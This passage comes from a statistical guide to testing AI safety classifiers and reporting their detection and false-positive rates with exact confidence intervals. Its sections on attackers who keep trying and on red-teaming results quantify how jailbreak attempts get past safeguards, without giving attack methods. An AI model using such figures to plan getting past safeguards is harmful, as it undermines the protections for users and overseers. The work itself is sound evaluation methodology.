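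$$\frac{1}{(s+c-1)^2}\left[\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n} + \frac{p^2 s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2 c(1-c)}{m_0}\right].$$

More labels from the judge reduce only the first term. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) bases an interval on this formula, after adding a few successes and failures to each count, as Agresti and Coull did.

Suppose a judge calls 770 of 1,000 flagged prompts harmful. On a calibration set, it correctly labels 85 of 100 harmful prompts and 95 of 100 harmless ones. The corrected precision is $(0.77+0.95-1)/0.80 = 90\%$, and Lee and colleagues' interval runs from 83% to 100%. An interval that treated the judge's labels as correct would run from 74% to 80%.

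The corrected interval relies on a large-sample approximation, so its coverage is not guaranteed in small samples. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* lists versions of Clopper–Pearson for the corrected rate, but these treat $s$ and $c$ as known. A tester who needs a guarantee can compute separate Bonferroni limits for $p^*$, $s$ and $c$, then use the combinations that give the widest interval. In the example, this interval is 76% to 100%.

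The judge isn't worth using in this example. If people had labelled 200 randomly chosen flagged prompts instead of the calibration set and found 180 harmful, the ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval would have been 85% to 94%. Whether a judge gives a smaller variance than human labels alone depends on the judge's accuracy and the true rate, and Lee and colleagues work out when it does.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantities to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. The paper describes its control of false certification as valid in finite samples, but the guarantee is only approximate because the critical value comes from the normal distribution with estimated variances. If the judge makes no errors on the calibration set, the formula treats the judge as perfect, which is a long-known defect of the Wald interval.

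### When the correction fails

Small calibration sets can make the corrected estimate useless. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of four corrected rates were negative. The correction also fails if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch with a reported defect rate of 0% in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When $p^*=0$, the formula gives zero or less for any judge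 that is better than chance.

More seriously, the judge's error rates may differ between the calibration set and the batch. Harmless prompts that a classifier wrongly flags tend to look harmful, so a judge will probably mislabel them more often than ordinary harmless prompts. If the judge's specificity on them is 60% instead of 95%, the precision in the example is 82%, not 90%.

Reusing one calibration set for several models can also produce a confident but wrong result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. One judge had a Youden index of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. With shared calibration, the estimated difference between the models was confidently negative, although the true difference was positive. Testers should therefore calibrate the judge separately for each classifier they compare.

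Prediction-powered inference avoids assumptions about the judge's errors. People label a random sample of the batch itself, and the estimate is

$$\hat p = \bar y_{\text{audit}} + \lambda\,(\bar j_{\text{all}} - \bar j_{\text{audit}}),$$

where $\bar y$ is the share that people call harmful, $\bar j$ is the share that the judge calls harmful, and $\lambda$ is chosen to reduce the variance. Because the audit is random, the term in brackets averages zero for a fixed $\lambda$, however bad the judge is. In simulations for *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), a method based on random audits stayed valid even when all the judges failed together on about 8% of items. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered estimates can be biased if the audited items come from a different source. For a small audit, the simplest exact answer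 is still a Clopper–Pearson interval for the audited items alone.

A tester can also calculate how many labels would have to change to overturn a result. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) does this for comparisons with 600 labels. Seven changes would have erased one difference, while another would have survived up to 49 changes.

### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Many classifiers produce a score, and the tester chooses the threshold above which a prompt counts as flagged. If the tester tries many thresholds on the test data and reports the best one, chance patterns in those data tend to inflate the reported performance. For example, a score that is pure noise has a true Youden index of zero at every threshold, but with 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts, the best observed index averages 0.17.

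*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measures this effect in medical data. Cutoffs chosen in samples of 100 people overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. *GuardNet* (2026) ranks safety classifiers by their F1 on 200 prompts, using the threshold that gave each classifier its highest F1 on those same prompts, so its scores are probably too high.

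The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of prompts and count errors on another. Once the threshold is fixed, the new counts are binomial and the exact intervals apply. *Gate AI* (2026) chose one threshold on held-out data, with a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and used it for all 16 of its benchmarks to avoid tuning the threshold for each one, a common weakness of published results.

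With only 20 harmful prompts, splitting the data leaves few in each part. A tester can avoid splitting by setting the threshold from the harmless prompts alone, using a rule fixed in advance, such as allowing exactly 2 false alarms in 100. The interval for the detection rate remains exact because the harmful prompts do not affect the threshold. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the false-positive rate also stays valid if no two scores are tied. With $x$ false alarms allowed among $n$ harmless prompts, the true false-positive rate at the chosen threshold has a beta distribution with parameters $x+1$ and $n-x$, and the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is its 97.5% quantile. For 2 in 100, the interval is 0.2% to 7.0%.

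### Many harm categories

BeaverTails, one of the benchmarks that Hu uses, has 14 harm categories. If a tester reports 14 independent intervals, each with a coverage of exactly 95%, the chance that at least one misses its true value is

$$1 - 0.95^{14} = 51\%.$$

A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval usually misses the true rate less than 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 14 intervals misses can still exceed 5%. A Bonferroni correction limits each interval's error probability to $0.05/14$, which keeps the chance of any miss at 5% or less even if the categories are dependent. For 20 detections out of 20, the correction lowers the lower limit from 0.83 to $(0.025/14)^{1/20} = 0.73$.

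Whether the correction is needed depends on the claim. A developer who promises to release a classifier only if the lower limit is above 80% in all 14 categories does not need it. If the true detection rate in some category is 80% or lower, that category passes with a probability of at most 2.5%, and requiring the other 13 to pass as well can only make release less likely. But if the developer tests 14 categories and advertises those that passed, the correction is needed because each of the 14 tests could produce a false claim.

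Singling out the worst category after testing creates a similar problem. If the true detection rate is 95% in every category and each has 20 prompts, at least one category has a 67% chance of showing a rate of 85% or less. The number of comparisons grows even faster when classifiers are compared in pairs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten classifiers, which makes 45 pairs, and lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0011.

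### Test prompts that differ from real traffic

An interval based on a random sample of last month's traffic applies only to that month's traffic. An interval based on a benchmark that somebody wrote or compiled applies to other prompts that the same process might have produced, because the benchmark is not a random sample of any traffic. A tester has to argue separately that real prompts resemble those prompts.

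Young's results show that a classifier's accuracy on some prompts can fall far outside a narrow interval for its overall accuracy. Qwen3Guard-8B labelled 85.3% of 1,445 prompts correctly, with an interval of 83.4% to 87.1%, but its accuracy was 91.0% on the 1,300 public prompts and 33.8% on the 145 newly written ones. Young suspects that the developers had trained the classifier on the public prompts. The mix of prompts may also explain part of the gap, because 600 of the public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were.

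Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested this more systematically with classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations, leaving out one dataset at a time and then testing on it. On one dataset, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included prompts from the same source and 69.1% when it did not. With 10,000 test prompts, the exact interval for the first figure is about one percentage point wide. Across six datasets with only malicious prompts, the detection rate for unseen sources ranged from 43% to 99%. Fomin found that the activations identify a prompt's source dataset very reliably, so a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the harm.

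Splitting the data at random into training and test sets can hide the problem. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), accuracy was 100% on a random tenth of the data but 75.5% when most of the test attacks were of types absent from training. The developers had built the prompts from shared templates, and 70% of the randomly chosen test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

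False-positive rates can change between datasets even when the tester has set the threshold carefully. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), thresholds set for 5% false positives gave 5% to 6% on new data from the same benchmark and 17% to 20% on a different benchmark. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds on 200 curated instructions and applied them to real user prompts. One detector's false-positive rate rose from the intended 5% to between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model it monitored. Sampling error can't explain this increase, since the exact interval for 10 false alarms in 200 ends at 9%. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), a threshold taken from one dataset flagged all 120 harmless conversations from another.

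Comparisons between classifiers may be more stable across benchmarks than their error rates. Hu found that error rates differed between seven benchmarks, but the ranking of five general-purpose models stayed the same when any one benchmark was left out.

Errors in the false-positive rate are fairly easy to remedy. Most traffic is harmless, so a random sample of a few hundred real prompts gives a usable interval, and another sample can set the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues found that setting thresholds on user prompts controlled false positives better, but also revealed that the detectors mostly missed some types of attack. Detection rates are harder to estimate, because a random sample of traffic contains few harmful prompts. Testers can use several datasets from unrelated sources, keep each one out of training, and report the lowest detection rate along with the average.

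### Attackers who keep trying

Even a perfectly representative sample of past traffic can't show what a determined attacker will do after being blocked. If a classifier detects each harmful prompt with probability $d$ and an attacker makes $k$ independent tries, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - d^k.$$

If a classifier detects 99% of harmful prompts, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. To keep that chance below 5%, the classifier could miss no more than about one harmful prompt in 1,950.

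Real attack attempts are not independent, and the average detection rate doesn't show how they depend on each other. A measured rate of 99% could mean that the classifier misses each prompt 1% of the time, or that it always catches 99% of prompts and always misses the rest. In the second case, an attacker who picks one prompt at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, while one who has learned which prompts get through succeeds every time. Fomin notes that stable performance across datasets is no evidence of robustness to adaptive attackers, and cites work in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

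Variation in the chatbot's responses adds to the uncertainty. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) finds that tests with one response per prompt underestimate harmful behaviour, because a chatbot may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

Several defences can help a great deal if they fail independently. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) calculates that the number of attacks needed to get through grows exponentially with the number of independent defences. If two independent classifiers each miss 1% of prompts, an attacker who makes 100 tries has only a 1% chance of getting through at least once. But if the second classifier misses a fifth of the prompts that the first one misses, that chance rises to 18%. A developer can also reduce the number of tries, for example by suspending accounts after a few flagged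 prompts.

For a claim about attackers, the unit of the test should be an attacker or an amount of effort. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models an attacker's probability of success as a function of time spent. Exact intervals also work for tests that count attackers or effort. If 20 skilled testers each spend ten hours trying to get past the safeguards and none succeeds, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for the success rate is 17%, however many prompts they sent. That limit applies only to attackers with similar skills and the same amount of time.

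## How many prompts to test and what to report

If all 20 attacks in a test fail, the upper limit on their success rate is still 17%, which is too high to support most safety claims. Solving the same binomial formula for the number of tests shows how many a stronger claim needs.

Suppose a developer wants to claim, with one-sided 95% confidence, that a classifier's detection rate is at least $d_0$. If the classifier misses none of $n$ harmful prompts, the data support the claim when $d_0^{\,n} \le 0.05$, or

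$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln d_0}.$$

For 95%, 99% and 99.9%, this gives 59, 299 and 2,995 prompts. Since $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, the answer is always about 3 divided by the highest acceptable miss rate. If the plan allows up to $c$ misses, $n$ must be large enough that

$$\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}(1-d_0)^k d_0^{\,n-k} \le 0.05.$$

| Detection rate to support | No misses | Up to 1 miss | Up to 2 misses |
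|---|---|---|---|
| at least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| at least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| at least 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A plan that allows no misses needs the fewest prompts, but good classifiers often fail it. If the true detection rate is 99%, a classifier gets through 59 prompts without a miss only 55% of the time. It passes the 93-prompt plan, which allows one miss, 76% of the time, and the 124-prompt plan, which allows two, 87% of the time.

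The tester has to choose the plan before the test. Suppose the plan is to accept the classifier if it misses none of 59 prompts, but the tester sees one miss, adds 34 more prompts and accepts the classifier if it misses none of those. Under this procedure, a classifier with a true detection rate of 95% passes 7.5% of the time instead of at most 5%.

If readers will judge the claim by the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval, the numbers of prompts needed when the classifier misses none rise to 72, 368 and 3,688.

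### Claims about every harm category

Six prompts in each of 11 harm categories are enough to support a claim that the average detection rate is at least 95%, provided the classifier catches all 66. To support that claim for every category separately, the tester needs 59 prompts in each, or 649 in total.

As with the release rule in the previous section, this claim needs no Bonferroni correction. But a good classifier will almost never pass. If its true detection rate is 99% in every category, it has a 0.15% chance of detecting all 649 prompts. A plan with 208 prompts per category, or 2,288 harmful prompts in total, supports the same 95% claim while allowing up to five misses in each category. The same classifier passes this plan in all 11 categories about 81% of the time. These counts assume independent prompts, so 59 rewordings of one request are not a substitute for 59 different requests.

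### Planning for a chosen interval width

Testers who want to describe a classifier's performance, with no particular threshold in mind, can choose the number of prompts based on how wide an interval they want. The table shows some of Anglin's sample sizes for a 95% Agresti–Coull interval.

| Expected rate | ±2.5 points | ±5 points | ±10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 983 | 245 | 61 |
| 90% | 562 | 145 | 40 |
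| 95% | 314 | 93 | 31 |

Halving the interval's width takes up to four times as many prompts. Only harmful prompts count toward the detection rate, so a tester who samples from traffic that is 1% harmful would have to label about 14,500 items to find 145 harmful ones. The margin of a Clopper–Pearson interval is wider by about $1/(2n)$, or a third of a percentage point with 145 prompts.

Even when the interval is narrow, a test can reliably support a claimed minimum detection rate only if the classifier's true rate is above that minimum. If the true rate is 90%, 145 prompts will typically give a lower limit near 85%, and no number of prompts will reliably support a claim of "at least 90%".

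### Very low false-positive rates

The same numbers apply to false alarms. To support a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, a tester needs to run 2,995 harmless prompts without a false alarm. To support a rate of at most 0.01%, the tester needs 29,956.

Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks operate in this range. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, which is 19 conversations. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 19 in 5,000 is 0.23% to 0.59%. (This treats all 19 as extra refusals. If the guarded system also answered some conversations that the unguarded one refused, 19 is a net figure and the interval should be wider.)

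*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successor system had a refusal rate of 0.05% in a month of production traffic. It compares four systems with rates from 0.036% to 0.073%, but doesn't give the number of conversations behind each rate. Estimating a rate of 0.05% to within a fifth of its value either way takes about 192,000 conversations, enough to produce about 96 refusals. Telling 0.036% from 0.038% with separate samples would take about seven million conversations per system. Anthropic may well have that much traffic, and publishing the counts would let readers check. The refusal rate also counts any correct refusals of harmful requests, so the false-positive rate may be lower.

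### What published evaluations report

The most complete example is an independent benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including specialised safety classifiers and general-purpose models prompted to act as classifiers. Its set of user prompts has 100 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories and 300 harmless ones.

Developers' own papers more often report F1 on public benchmarks. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) does this, as does the academic paper *RealGuard* (2026).

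| Source | Test items | Metrics | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waibl and colleagues | 100 per harm category, 300 harmless | detection rate, false-positive rate | Wilson |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | 5,000 conversations | increase in refusal rate | none with the 0.38% figure |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 198,000 to 695,000 attack queries per system | refusal rate, serious vulnerabilities per query | none |
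| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | public benchmarks | F1 | none |
| *RealGuard* | 89 to 2,210 per set in its adversarial tests | F1 | none |

Waibl and colleagues' results are easy to recompute because every category has 100 prompts. They ran each classifier five times, and for the counts below we assume that a whole-number average means that every run gave the same count. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

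| Classifier and category | Detected | Published Wilson interval | Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (Alibaba), CBRN | 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% | 96.4% to 100% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, integrity and quality | 88 of 100 | 80% to 93% | 80.0% to 93.6% |
| omni-moderation (OpenAI), physical harm | 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% | 88.7% to 98.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta), harmful manipulation | 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% | 39.8% to 60.2% |
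| ShieldGemma-2B (Google), privacy | 0 of 100 | 0% to 4% | 0% to 3.6% |

With 100 prompts, the choice between Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals hardly matters. The number of prompts matters much more. To support a detection rate of 95% with 100 prompts, a classifier can miss at most one. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, the leader on this test, meets that limit in four of the 11 categories. The 300 harmless prompts are just enough to support a false-positive rate below 1% if there are no false alarms.

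Waibl and colleagues were right to base their intervals on the 100 prompts per category rather than the 500 results from five runs. Repeating a run measures how much a classifier's answers vary on the same prompts, which turned out to be very little, but gives no information about how the classifier would do on other prompts.

One of their jailbreak sets is a harder case because its 8,233 harmful prompts are all built from ten requests. They estimate a design effect of about 53, which reduces the effective sample to about 155, and they widen the intervals to match. For Lakera Guard, a commercial classifier, the widened interval is 98.1% to 99.5%, but it relies on a variance estimated from only ten groups, one per request. Without any assumption about how similar the prompts within a group are, the lower limit for new requests cannot exceed 69.2% with ten requests, even with no misses. The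 narrow interval is more believable for new attack methods applied to the same ten requests.

Cunningham and colleagues' red-teaming tests, where people try to defeat the safeguards, found few serious vulnerabilities despite the large number of queries. The older system had 13 in 695,000 queries and the final one had 1 in 198,000. The Clopper–Pearson intervals are 10 to 32 and 0.1 to 28 per million queries, respectively. An exact test of whether the two rates are equal gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.30, so these counts alone don't show that the final system is more robust. These calculations also make the results look more precise than they are, because they treat queries as independent, while an attacker may spend 30 hours refining one attack. The paper has other evidence for the final system, including that no attack in the programme got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

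F1 scores are the hardest results to check, because a reader can't recover the counts from them. One of RealGuard's adversarial sets has only 89 examples. Even if all 89 were harmful, a detection rate near 80% would have a margin of error of more than eight points. *GLiGuard* describes macro-averaged F1, which gives each class equal weight, as the standard protocol in this field. This standard is awkward for small tests, because André and colleagues found in medical imaging that macro averages need more observations for reliable intervals than averages that count each case equally. The necessary sample in their study ranged from a few dozen cases to several thousand.

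The Qwen3Guard report's averages for the Chinese and multilingual tests have another problem, which is that they use whichever of the classifier's two modes scored better on each benchmark. Strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. Picking the better mode makes the averages too favourable, as choosing a threshold on the test data would. The difference between modes can be large. On the prompts of Waibl and colleagues, the 8B model detects 94.9% in strict mode and 82.3% in loose mode.

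Some papers outside AI safety also omit confidence intervals. Anglin informally searched for psychology articles that used language models and reported performance metrics, and found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

### Guidance from standards bodies

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft of voluntary practices with a section on analysing and reporting results. In February, it published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which announced a report in which evaluators are asked to state their statistical model and its assumptions.

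The February report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The intervals for detection rates in the tables above are for generalized accuracy, which is what nearly all buyers of a classifier care about. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a reader who cares only about these 100 prompts needs no interval, because 88 detections is the exact result.

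NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, a kind of regression that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system. In its example with 22 language models, the method gave narrower intervals than simple averages. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, and a test of one classifier on 20 prompts provides little data to check them.

NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, has also published guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It explains that the number of test items affects statistical power and suggests a power analysis. But it doesn't cover safeguard testing or the interpretation of results, and someone reporting on a safety classifier needs guidance on both.

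### When a large-sample interval is good enough

Bowyer and colleagues warn against using large-sample intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. That advice is sensible for mid-range accuracies, but when errors are rare, the expected number of errors is a better guide than the number of items. The table gives the probability, which should be about 2.5%, that the upper limit of a 95% Wald interval falls below the true error rate. It applies to any large test with a low error rate.

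| Expected number of errors | Probability that the upper limit is too low |
|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5% |
| 5 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 3.9% |
| 50 | 3.4% |

A reasonable rule is to use the Wald interval only to describe a result, and only when the tester expects at least 50 errors and at least 50 correct labels in the relevant row. It is acceptable for a test of 200 harmful prompts with a miss rate of 25%, where 50 errors are expected. It is unreliable for a test of 10,000 harmless prompts with a true false-positive rate of 0.02%, where only two are expected. For 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations, the Wald interval is 0.21% to 0.55%, while the exact interval is 0.23% to 0.59%.

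The rule is most useful for complicated metrics, where an exact calculation can be slow. For a single rate, the exact interval is just as easy to compute.

### A reporting procedure

1. Give the raw counts for every harm category, including the items on which the classifier gave no verdict, and say how you scored those. One model tested by Waibl and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b, gave a usable verdict on only 1,124 of 1,400 prompts on average. For another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the false-positive rate on jailbreak tests was 14.4% when they counted the provider's safety stops as blocks and 3.5% when they excluded them. No sampling interval covers a difference like that. For two classifiers tested on the same prompts, also give the number of prompts that only one of them caught.
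2. Describe the sampling design. Say where the prompts came from and whether you fixed the number of harmful ones in advance. Name the classifier's version, mode, threshold and test date. GPT-5.2's detection rate was 4.3 points lower than in a run about six months earlier, for reasons Waibl and colleagues could not identify.
3. State the unit of independence, such as a prompt, a request with several wordings, or an attacker. Give the number of units.
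4. Define the metric. For a weighted sum, list the weights, and for precision or F1, give the harmful share of items. Fix all of these before looking at the counts.
5. Name the interval method, not just the confidence level. "95% CI" could mean any of the methods in the table below.
6. Say whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided, and how many intervals or categories you examined. Use a one-sided bound for a claim that a rate is above or below a threshold.
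7. Name the software and its version. SciPy, a Python library, calculates Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals with its `binomtest` function. The lower or upper end of a two-sided 90% Clopper–Pearson interval is the one-sided 95% bound. If the method uses a random search, report the number of draws and the spread over repeated runs.

The recommended intervals in the next table are for results that a decision depends on. The fallbacks are for descriptive tables or for cases where the exact calculation is too slow.

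| Metric | Test design | Recommended interval | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, false-positive rate | either design | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson, two-sided only |
| Accuracy | mixed sample | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson |
| Accuracy | fixed counts | exact interval for a weighted sum | score interval |
| Youden index, balanced accuracy, average over categories | fixed counts | exact interval for a weighted sum | score or closed-form fiducial interval |
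| Expected cost with three or more weights in a row | fixed counts | exact interval for a weighted sum | coverage-adjusted exact interval |
| Worst category's detection rate | fixed counts | lowest of the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bounds | none needed |
| Precision in the sampled population | mixed sample | Clopper–Pearson on the flagged items | Wilson |
| Precision in real traffic | fixed counts, known harmful share | exact test of each candidate value | separate Bonferroni limits for the two rates |
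| F1 | mixed sample | Clopper–Pearson without the true negatives, converted to F1 | Wilson, converted in the same way |
| F1 | fixed counts | exact test of each candidate value | credible interval with a beta distribution for each rate |
| Matthews correlation | either design | general exact method (xactonomial) | credible interval, with its prior stated |
| Detection rate with several wordings per request | groups of related prompts | exact interval with requests as units | Wilson with the effective sample size |
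| Difference between two classifiers | same prompts | exact paired interval | adjusted Wald interval for pairs |

For the invented classifier that flagged 18 of 20 harmful prompts and 1 of 50 harmless ones, a complete statement could read as follows.

> We tested one version of the classifier on 20 harmful prompts from a single category and 50 harmless prompts. We fixed both numbers in advance, wrote each prompt separately and set the threshold on other data. The classifier gave a verdict on all 70 prompts and flagged 18 harmful prompts and 1 harmless prompt. The detection rate was 90% (95% Clopper–Pearson interval 68.3% to 98.8%) and the false-positive rate was 2% (0.05% to 10.6%). The Youden index was 0.88 (exact interval 0.674 to 0.972, from a list of all 1,071 possible tables). If 1% of real traffic is harmful, the estimated precision is 31% (exact interval 8% to 94%). All intervals are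 two-sided and unadjusted for the number of metrics. We calculated the first two with SciPy and the others with our own published code. The intervals cover chance in the choice of prompts, but not wrong labels, differences between our prompts and real traffic, or attackers who adapt to the classifier.
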